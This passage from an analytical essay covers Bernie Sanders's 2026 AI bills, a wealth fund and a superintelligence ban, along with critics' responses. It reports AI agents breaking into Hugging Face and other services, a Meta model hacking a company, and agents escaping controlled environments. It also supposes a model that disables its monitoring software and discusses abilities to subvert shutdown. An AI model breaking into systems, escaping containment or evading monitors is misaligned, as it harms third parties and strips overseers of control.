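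Sanders called this a one-time tax, but the bill would also keep the public's share at half. Whenever the company issued more stock, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number of shares.

### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes the lists as bipartisan. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House would write three. Both were Republicans in June 2026. The two leaders would have to consult senior members of both parties about five of the seats, and no party could hold more than four.

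The summary also describes a seat for "AI safety expertise," but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former OpenAI product manager could hold the seat two years after leaving the company.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would choose representatives to sit on company boards and pursue the same goals. Directors normally have to act in the interests of a company's shareholders, but the bill protects these representatives from lawsuits if they put the public goals first.

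The fund would receive half of every class of stock, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to control their companies. A founder who had 60% of the votes would be left with 30%. The government would hold exactly half of the votes, enough to block a proposal that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

### What the public would receive

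Sanders estimated that the fund, which would own half of each taxed company, would be worth $7 trillion. The companies would therefore have to be worth about $14 trillion together. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could account for only part of that, and most of it would have to come from chipmakers such as Nvidia, then worth about $5 trillion, and from the AI businesses of the largest technology companies.

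The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. That is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per US resident. The payment would be yearly, despite the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). By contrast, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that Norway's lawmakers may spend no more than 3% of their fund a year. At that rate, Sanders's fund would pay $210 billion, or roughly $600 per resident.

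| | At Sanders's estimate | If share prices halve |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the taxed companies | $14 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Value of the fund | $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Payout at 5% | $350 billion, about $1,000 each | $175 billion, about $500 each |
| Payout at 3% | $210 billion, about $600 each | $105 billion, about $300 each |

Because the bill bases payments on the fund's average value over twelve months, a crash would lower them gradually. If prices halved in the middle of a year, each recipient would still get about $750 from that year's 5% payout.

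A fall of this size is possible. The economist Dean Baker, in The National Memo's *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, pointed out that Nvidia's stock market value had peaked at about 20% of US GDP, compared with less than 6% for Microsoft in the bubble of the late 1990s. A column in GeekWire argued that the public would lose nothing in a crash because it would not have paid for its shares, but families might by then rely on the payments. The bill also forbids using the fund's money to rescue AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicted that lenders would expect a rescue anyway. The bill does not stop Congress from paying for one with other money.

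The harder problem is getting cash from the shares. Munis noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. When reporters asked Sanders about this, he said, "We will see what happens." For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half of the shares. An essay published by the LPE Project suggested selling some of the shares regularly, on the view that the fund was large enough to do this without losing influence. But if the fund received no dividends and sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. It would probably still be the largest shareholder in most of the companies, but it could no longer block a vote by itself.

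### Whether public votes would slow AI down

When he introduced the bill, Sanders said of AI that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down," according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A public stake might have changed the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and then lost to the company's main investor. The bill would make the largest investor a commission with a duty to promote public safety.

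However, shareholders seldom vote on whether to train a particular model, and executives make many such decisions without asking the board. If the fund's representatives held half the board seats, they could block a new data center, but they would need another director's vote to order the chief executive to stop training in the existing ones. In a race between AI companies, work would usually continue while the board was deadlocked.

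The bill also forbids the commission from coordinating a halt across AI companies, which is what safety advocates would most want from a common owner. They have long argued that companies hurry because their rivals do. A shareholder with half of every leading American company could ask them all to stop at the same time, so that none would fall behind the others. But the commission may not use its votes in competing companies with the purpose or effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. If it blocked similar models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same month, a court could easily find that it had broken this rule. Blocking only one company's model would give the others an advantage.

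The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, because the fund's representatives would have the same goals on every company's board. This was a criticism, but a safety advocate might hope it was right. Sanders could have solved the problem by adding a short exception for safety decisions.

The tax on new shares might slow AI more than the votes would. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the tax and wants to raise $10 billion for computers by selling stock. It has to give the fund as many new shares as it sells. The company would then be worth $110 billion, and the fund's half would grow from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors would insist on getting $10 billion worth of stock, so the existing private owners would be left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Companies would therefore sell less stock. They might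 borrow more, which would increase the danger of a debt crisis, or build less. Companies that depend on investors' money would suffer most, while a chipmaker with large profits could pay for its own growth.

Published reactions from the AI safety community are few and informal. ScienceMon (2026) posted *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the op-ed, before the bill's text was public. One commenter, MichaelDickens, thought the plan would weaken companies' incentive to race but had "basically nothing to do with x-risk" (existential risk). Another hoped there would be more room to discuss extinction once people were less afraid of corporate domination.

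### A public with money at stake

Several critics thought the fund would turn the public against restraining AI. The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, listed four fears on the left: extreme inequality, lost jobs, damage to people's ability to think, and a superintelligence that enslaves humanity. He thought the fund would address the first but worsen the other three, because AI companies make more money as they automate more work and build more capable systems. He called it potentially the greatest public relations victory the industry could hope for. Nolan wanted the government to regulate and tax the companies instead, and added that a government that issues its own currency can send people money without owning stock.

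Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, similarly expected officials in a government that owned AI stock to clear away regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also warned that regulators might hesitate to enforce rules that lowered the value of a company the government partly owned.

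If Congress ordered a pause that cut the companies' value by 30%, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to $700 per person. A family of four would lose $1,200 a year, and the industry's super PACs would certainly cite that loss in arguing against a pause.

The bill partly addresses this objection. Nathan Sanders and Schneier compared the fund's managers to pension trustees, whose legal duty to earn returns overwhelms their other intentions. The commission would have no such duty, since its only financial goal is solvency. But members of Congress would still have constituents who wanted larger checks. A commenter on the forum replied that the US economy already depends on AI companies doing well, so the fund would add little to the pressure. The commenter also doubted that a pause would hurt the companies financially, because their losses came from training ever larger models.

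Both sides cited Norway. Nathan Sanders and Schneier thought dependence on oil companies had held back its climate policy, while the forum commenter thought it had taken the green transition seriously. Norway is a poor precedent in any case, because its fund cannot own more than 10% of any listed company.

MichaelDickens suggested testing whether people with retirement accounts, most of which include some AI stock, view AI more favorably than people without them. He expected wealth and job security to confound the result, and guessed that people would still hate AI even if it paid them.

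Other critics worried about the power of the state. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said a government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, spy on Americans and withhold benefits from people who disobeyed (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Baker, who admires Sanders, asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over private business. The president could remove the commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing protections of this kind. Sanders himself said he did not have great confidence that Trump would do the right thing about AI, according to Common Dreams.

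Nathan Sanders and Schneier preferred to raise revenue and influence the technology by separate means. The revenue would come from a tax such as Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centers' energy use, which would also make training large models more expensive. Governments would influence the technology by building public AI models that private companies had to match or beat. Their example was Apertus, a Swiss model that is far more openly documented than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models but much less capable. A public model that weak would not add to the danger of losing control of AI, but it would put little pressure on the leading companies.

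### Proposals from the AI field

People who work on AI had been suggesting ways to share its profits for years. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a "windfall clause," a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits ever exceeded about 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than $1 trillion a year. Because the threshold is so high, the promise costs a company almost nothing while nobody expects to reach it. The clause would also pay out nothing until one company was already extraordinarily powerful, and it would give the public no votes.

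OpenAI made a more immediate offer. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025 and that OpenAI published a plan for a public wealth fund in April 2026. Altman met Sanders in June and told him that he supported public equity but not a 50% stake. The Financial Times later reported that Altman had floated a 5% stake, which other leading AI companies would match. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* called this a bad bargain. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would have $700 billion, and a 5% payout from the fund would come to about $100 per person. A 5% stake would also be too small to block company decisions.

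According to the bill's findings, industry leaders support an AI sovereign wealth fund. This accurately describes OpenAI's position, and the bill also quotes Anthropic on a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. It is a less accurate description of Elon Musk's position, because his quoted remark is about federal checks and does not mention public ownership.

Trump preferred voluntary stakes too. He told reporters that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better." That is close to what Nolan feared. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and give the government a reason to help the company grow.

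The "intelligence curse," an argument Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in 2025, provides a more fundamental reason for spreading ownership. They compared AI to oil. A government that relies on taxes from wages needs healthy, educated workers, who can strike or vote it out. Rulers who rely on oil money need their citizens less and often neglect them. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments everywhere might need people just as little. Drago and Laine share the populists' concern with workers' bargaining power, but their argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than many on the labor left expect.

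A commenter on the forum called a wealth fund a good answer to this problem. It would give people a claim on AI's earnings after their work had lost its value. But the bill leaves the payments to Congress, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could stop sending them. Such payments can also vary. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's own findings, and Reason attributed the swings partly to the state taking money for its budget. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI stock into Trump Accounts, personal investment accounts for children. Individually owned stock is harder for a government to take back, but spreading out ownership would divide the votes that Sanders wanted to use together.

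### Power concentration as shared ground

Experts on AI risk take power concentration about as seriously as the dangers that safety advocates usually stress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030, gave their reasons, and could change their ratings after reading one another's answers. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" came fourth, at 3.47 on a five-point severity scale, just behind dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49.

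The experts put the chance that power centralization would cause a catastrophe at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. For AI misalignment, the figures were about 17% and 9%. When each expert chose their top three concerns from the list, 23.5% picked power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, so these figures are not estimates of extinction risk. They also average the panel's opinions and don't measure how often such events happen. The main difficulty for an alliance between safety advocates and populists is that the item combines two concerns. An expert who feared a coup by the owner of a powerful AI and one who feared a wider gap between rich and poor would both have given it a high score.

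A $1,000 check would make the distribution of wealth a little fairer, but public ownership could worsen the concentration of power. The study defines the risk as power and resources gathering in "certain entities or groups," and a government with half the votes in every large AI company would be such a group.

Public ownership would also not address misalignment, which the study lists separately. OpenAI would train its models by the same methods if it were half publicly owned. Its agents broke into Hugging Face a month after Sanders introduced his bill, and there is no evidence that any shareholder had requested the break-in.

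The design of the shares can also separate money from control. Baker suggested that all companies pay their income tax in non-voting stock. A populist who mainly wanted higher incomes for working people could accept this, but safety advocates would gain nothing from it. Some governments hold a "golden share" in a company, which carries a veto over certain decisions and little or no claim on the profits. A golden share in each AI developer might let officials stop the training of a dangerous model, but it would not reduce billionaires' wealth.

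## Autumn 2026: The bill to ban superintelligence

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Bernie Sanders stopped trying to restrain AI indirectly, through buildings or stock. On September 3, 2026, he and Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, which they introduced on September 23.

They could cite several incidents from that summer. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also got into four other publicly available services. Besides the three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude, a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave it internet access. Because the mistake was human, the Meta case is weak evidence about whether a model can escape on its own. But nobody at Meta had meant the model to attack a real company.

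### The companies' own calls to slow down

By September some AI executives were asking for restraint too. On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that calls for more oversight had put Amodei, Altman and Musk at odds with President Trump.

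These calls made it harder to dismiss Sanders as a crank, but they also fit the argument of left-wing critics who think talk of extinction is industry marketing. Sanders responded by treating the executives' words as promises. His office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." The office recalled that major companies had said they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely. According to MeriTalk, the office complained that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words."

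That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which described in *Path to Astra* (2026) how it had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. But OpenAI had decided by itself when to stop and restart, and Sanders and Casar wanted the government to decide.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. A system would meet the definition if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

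The sponsors had narrowed the definition since the announcement. In the first summary, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By September 23, a system had to exceed people across most domains, and the published summary no longer mentioned easy modification. The sponsors had also dropped a reference to "undermining" the US government. That was sensible, since a program that writes effective propaganda might be said to undermine a government without threatening humanity.

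The narrower wording is easier to defend in a debate about banning useful software. But it may let a company build a system just under the limit that needs only a minor upgrade to exceed it.

Another change matters more for loss of control. The September 3 statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, proposed to outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands." Under the later release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a new department would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. This assumes that somebody knows how to remove them. Safety researchers can train a model to comply in tests, but many doubt they could tell whether a very capable model would also comply outside tests.

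Casar described the danger as superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI." This covers both the populist fear of an all-powerful owner and the safety movement's fear of a machine that nobody controls.

### The pause and the new department

The bill also creates a second category below superintelligence, called "advanced AI." Stan reports that it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The bill would immediately stop work on these systems.

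Engineers commonly estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (pieces of words) in its training text, then multiplying by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, and the company could carry on. If the company added two trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, and it would have to stop.

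Companies passed the threshold years ago, so it would cover far more than a handful of future models. It would also become less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations now would take 10^25 in two years, and soon afterwards companies could build its equal without reaching the threshold. In 2025, Anton Leicht had used the 10^25 figure as an example of a demand that a mass movement would be unable to drop after experts no longer supported it.

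The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before it deployed a system. The department, advised by scientists, would also monitor the most capable systems at every stage, whereas the March moratorium had asked only for review before release. It would look for warning signs such as a system's ability to change its own functions.

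Government departments usually have vacancies, so a court could read the "fully staffed" condition as making the pause permanent. The greater danger for safety advocates is that the pause could be too short. A president who wanted faster AI could quickly appoint friends of the industry, have them publish lenient rules and declare the condition met. Dean Baker had asked why progressives would give Trump power over private business through a wealth fund, and the same question applies to a department he would staff.

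Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty," which, according to MeriTalk, means being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Under SB 53, by contrast, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Officials could order a company to delete a model's parameters, but they would have to be sure that neither a thief nor the model itself had made another copy.

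### How officials would classify a system

Under the bill, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would clearly be advanced AI, so the company that trained it would have to stop work on it until the department has rules. The definitions are less clear about whether the model would also be superintelligence.

Suppose testers divide intellectual work into 20 domains, such as mathematics, law, programming and teaching. The results might look like this:

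| Compared with | Domains in which the model is better | Superintelligence under "most domains"? |
|---|---|---|
| The average adult | 17 of 20 (85%) | Yes |
| A typical professional in the field | 12 of 20 (60%) | Yes |
| The best human specialists | 4 of 20 (20%) | No |

The sponsors' summary compares AI with "human" performance but doesn't specify which of these people it means. Whether a model is banned also depends on how its skills are divided into domains. If the model is excellent at mathematics and poor at managing staff, a tester who counts algebra, geometry and statistics separately will bring it closer to a ban than one who treats mathematics as a single domain.

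Under the September 3 wording, the model might fail even the strictest comparison, because somebody could "easily" modify it into a superintelligence if a week of extra training would put it ahead of the best specialists in 11 domains. The later wording would let the company keep the model as it is and wait for a charter.

The other half of the definition covers the power to destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so officials would have to infer it from narrower skills. They might find, for example, that a model can hack well-defended networks, copy itself to other computers and plan for months, but refuses requests to do harm. The model would still have those capabilities, and people often find ways around refusals. Officials would also need to decide how much help from people or luck a system could need and still meet the definition, since many systems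 could contribute to a catastrophe if enough other things went wrong.

The word "system" is also unclear. One of OpenAI's agents acting alone might have posed little danger to Hugging Face, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages. A law could treat them as one system or as 1,200. A specialized biology model trained with 10^23 operations would be far too small for the pause to cover, but it might meet the second half of the definition if it could design a virus that killed most people, even with no knowledge outside biology.

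The sponsors' summary says that no "person or entity" may build superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Congress would therefore have to state clearly that the ban applies to the Pentagon. Safety advocates would want this because a military laboratory could lose control of a system just as a company could. Populists who fear concentrated power would also have reason to insist on it.

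These questions matter because a company with an advanced system only has to wait, while a company with a superintelligence has to destroy it, and its employees may go to prison. Courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids. The department could reduce the problem by publishing tests and scores, and safety researchers would probably write many of the tests.

### From data centers to superintelligence

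In six months Sanders had moved from a populist bill with a safety condition to something close to the safety community's own program.

| | March 2026: data center moratorium | September 2026: superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence, permanently; training of advanced AI, temporarily |
| What ends the temporary halt | Laws on safety, shared wealth and data centers, and an express decision by Congress | A staffed department with clear rules |
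| Demands on jobs, wealth and electricity | Many | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Other countries | No AI chips for countries without comparable laws, including on labor | International agreements, work with allies, and policies such as export controls |

The emphasis changed, starting with the reasons given for legislation. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) opened its warnings with Elon Musk, citing his fortune, his forecast that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and his remark that AI was like "summoning the demon." The dangers listed in the September release are AI models that hack computers, create new viruses and automate the research needed to build smarter AI. Casar said the bill would immediately halt the last of these, known as recursive self-improvement. The populism remains mainly in the description of the opponents as oligarchs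 and Big Tech chief executives.

Safety advocates had asked for nearly everything else in the bill. Many of them wanted a halt to development rather than to construction, a treaty against superintelligence, and inspection of the most capable systems. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 set conditions for ending the prohibition. Sanders's bill goes further in one respect, as it includes no such conditions.

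The September bill also addresses much of Nat Purser's complaint that the moratorium was a grab bag. Sanders kept his economic demands in separate bills, such as the one for a wealth fund, so a senator who feared loss of control and disliked public ownership could now vote for the ban without the wealth fund. But separate bills also give safety advocates and economic populists less reason to support each other's causes. Under the March moratorium, Congress would have had to satisfy both camps before construction could restart, whereas it could now give safety advocates all they wanted without helping laid-off workers.

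At least for Sanders, this is evidence against the view that populists would use the safety movement's warnings and then drop its demands. It is weaker evidence about the wider populist left, because two legislators can rewrite a messaging bill without asking the residents who campaign against data centers.

### Endorsements and doubts

Some of the bill's first endorsements came from people at the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself, expected the present course to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

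The signatures are evidence against the claim that the extinction warning is only advertising, because the AI employees who signed supported a law that would stop their employers' most advanced work and could send colleagues to prison. Only a few signed, so the signatures don't show what most AI employees think. Michaël Trazzi had aimed his March protest at employees like those who signed.

Outside the companies, people's views of the bill depend on what they want from AI policy. PauseAI wants a global pause, and the bill provides about as much of one as a single country can enact, with a halt at home and an instruction to negotiate abroad. Advocates who worry about polarization have a reason to hesitate, because both sponsors are on the left and call their opponents oligarchs. Republicans who also fear superintelligence might find it easier to vote for the same bill if it had other sponsors.

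The September bill would give unions little directly. The sponsors' summary mentions no bargaining rights, notice before an employer introduces AI, or help for people who lose their jobs. However, a pause on training is easier for the building trades to accept than a ban on data center construction. Leigh Phillips, defending Sanders in Jacobin on September 17, warned the left against treating blue-collar workers as "class traitors," a charge that electricians and pipefitters who build data centers might well face. Their work could continue under the bill, although companies that could not train larger models would probably order fewer data centers.

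Left-wing magazines gave the argument for a ban more space than they had given the extinction warning a few years earlier. In These Times published Sanders's case for it the same day as Phillips's article. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asked why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Readers who accept that argument can support restraint while remaining unsure about Hinton's numbers, which may be the easiest position for much of the left to hold.

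The left-wing journalist Chris Hedges interviewed the historian Jill Lepore in October for *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*. In his introduction, he said the greatest risk came from "military-contracting capitalists" such as Altman and Musk rather than from the technology. Yet he opened the conversation with an Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction and the swarm of agents at Hugging Face, and he feared that the next escape might end worse. Lepore wanted public oversight of the companies. She also thought data centers had made people more aware of AI's dangers by revealing the physical infrastructure behind it.

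Her remark points to AI's environmental effects, which Sanders's September bill does not address. According to an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats, Sanders's own voters, drove much of the increase.

Opponents of any halt mainly argued that if American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the United States would lose the race without making anyone safer. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors under that treaty could count missiles, but a forbidden training run may look much like ordinary computing from outside a data center. The comparison therefore supports negotiating but does not show that an AI treaty could be enforced. The bill would also ban superintelligence in the United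 States whether or not China agreed, which might show good faith or give away something American negotiators could have traded.

### Voluntary rules and the White House accord

Other politicians responded to the same incidents with far milder proposals. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

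ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes other federal efforts on AI. In June, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments. Trump also planned an "AI Force" and an AI czar.

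He also told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence." If the name catches on, Sanders will have to explain that he does not want to ban all artificial intelligence.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

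Suppose an auditor finds that a company's new model disables the software monitoring it during tests. Under the accord, the auditor would tell the company and perhaps its board committee, and the company could still release the model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department would supervise the removal of that ability and could refuse to approve the model.

A left-wing populist would see the accord as a deal between a president and the billionaires he is supposed to regulate, which leaves the money and the decisions with the same people. Some safety advocates could see more value in it, because they have wanted outside audits since SB 1047, and an auditor with real access might discover a dangerous model that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the companies could appeal to them for the same reason. Other safety advocates, including those who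 want a pause, have good reason to side with the populists here, because an audit that cannot stop anything is of little use once a system is out of control. On this question, the division among safety advocates may matter more than the one between them and the left.

### The case against transhumanism

Sanders made his most ambitious attempt to join the two causes in an October essay in The Atlantic. РБК-Україна's *ШІ може загрожувати людству*, a Ukrainian news report on the essay, says he began by asking whether people should stay in charge of the Earth or give way to a new dominant species. He argued that a few of the richest men in technology were spending fortunes on AI while talking about merging with machines or being replaced by them.

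Sanders drew much of his evidence from technology leaders' own words. Altman had written in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and that they might fade away after starting digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it. Musk had described spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth as an achievement. Peter Thiel, a cofounder of Palantir, had hesitated when asked whether humanity should endure. Sanders traced these views to transhumanism, the belief that technology will let people overcome their biological limits, perhaps by creating a new species or living forever.

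He made the same case in a video speech. Shorouk News' *مستقبل البشرية لا يجب أن يُترك في أيدي مليارديرات التكنولوجيا*, an Egyptian account of the speech, adds that he cited Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, and a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for companies that are run by AI agents and would not need human shareholders. He also criticized Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic, for trying to persuade the Vatican that AI might be conscious.

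The essay makes an economic populist case for caring about human extinction. Sanders had previously accused the owners of AI companies mostly of risking everyone's lives for money, but here he suggests that some of them might accept human extinction. The essay also addresses Nathalie Maréchal's complaint that his April panel blamed machines and left out the people who build them.

It is less convincing as an account of the danger. Altman was guessing at possible futures nine years ago, and a pause in an interview is poor evidence of what someone wants for humanity. Sanders also exaggerated Amodei's position. He said in the speech that Amodei had opened the door to civil rights for AI models, but the statement he quoted was only that nobody knows whether they are conscious and that Anthropic is open to the possibility. A person could hold that view and still support a ban, since it is unwise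 to build a conscious being that nobody can control or treat fairly.

More important, humans could lose control of AI even if nobody wanted that to happen. Executives who despised transhumanism would still face competitive pressure to hurry, and their company could still build a system that resisted correction. Musk and Thiel selling their shares would not improve researchers' understanding of alignment.

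The attack could also apply to Sanders's allies. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to found AI safety, helped start the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanism is the first term in TESCREAL, a label Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres used to criticize both people who fear superintelligence and people who want it. Sanders adopted their criticism of the people building it, but joined those who fear it in asking for a ban. An opponent will find plenty to quote in Gebru and Torres's criticism of the safety movement.

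The argument that people should not be replaced may appeal even more to religious and right-wing populists than to the left. Sanders cited Pope Leo XIV's warning against treating a person as data, a cog or a commodity. Joe Allen, who conceived Humans First, published a book against transhumanism, *Dark Aeon*, in 2023. Both the pope and Allen can agree with the argument without supporting a tax on billionaires.

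According to РБК-Україна, Sanders also cited polls in which 91% of Americans said AI needed safeguards, 74% distrusted the heads of AI companies, and 73% feared that it could threaten humanity's survival. These figures don't show how people rank AI against other issues, so they are weak evidence that it would decide anyone's vote.

In the Ukrainian account, he called for a ban on superintelligence until mechanisms exist to guarantee safety. His bill would make the ban permanent. A conditional ban is closer to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and might attract people who hope for safe superintelligence one day, including many in the safety movement. It would also give companies a reason to keep claiming they had found such a mechanism.

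### The 2028 candidates and the bill's prospects

Politicians who might run for president in 2028 were more cautious. The Los Angeles Times wrote that potential candidates had rushed to release AI proposals in the weeks before the bill. Two governors proposed overseeing the industry while letting it keep growing. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI on September 22. A week earlier, Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom had moved somewhat toward the safety advocates' position since 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits.

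On the left, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already signed on to the March moratorium and its extinction warnings. Ro Khanna had opposed SB 1047 and had not called for a halt to data center construction. Casar became Sanders's partner in the House for the September bill. In an interview recalled in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), he said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists." By this he meant siding with working people who expect AI to make a few billionaires into trillionaires and everyone else "poorer, less safe and less free." This advice was broader than the bill, since a candidate could follow it by proposing a tax or a jobs program without mentioning superintelligence.

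Axios concluded that even if the bill failed, Sanders evidently believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. The bill was likely to fail because Republicans controlled Congress and had not agreed on even far weaker rules. According to the U.S. Senate, the March bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, and Common Dreams reported in December that Sanders planned to reintroduce the ban when the new Congress met in January 2027.

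## November 2026: The midterm elections and after

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, so Sanders will reintroduce his proposed ban on superintelligence in a friendlier Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by December 1 Democrats had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 seats in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

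Many commentators credited the result partly to anger about AI. Where people could vote directly on data centers, they nearly always voted for limits. It is much harder to show that the issue decided who won seats in Congress.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

News outlets published several different counts of the local measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45, five of which had no reported results. The best count is from The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted the votes on every measure. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on November 3 and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them.

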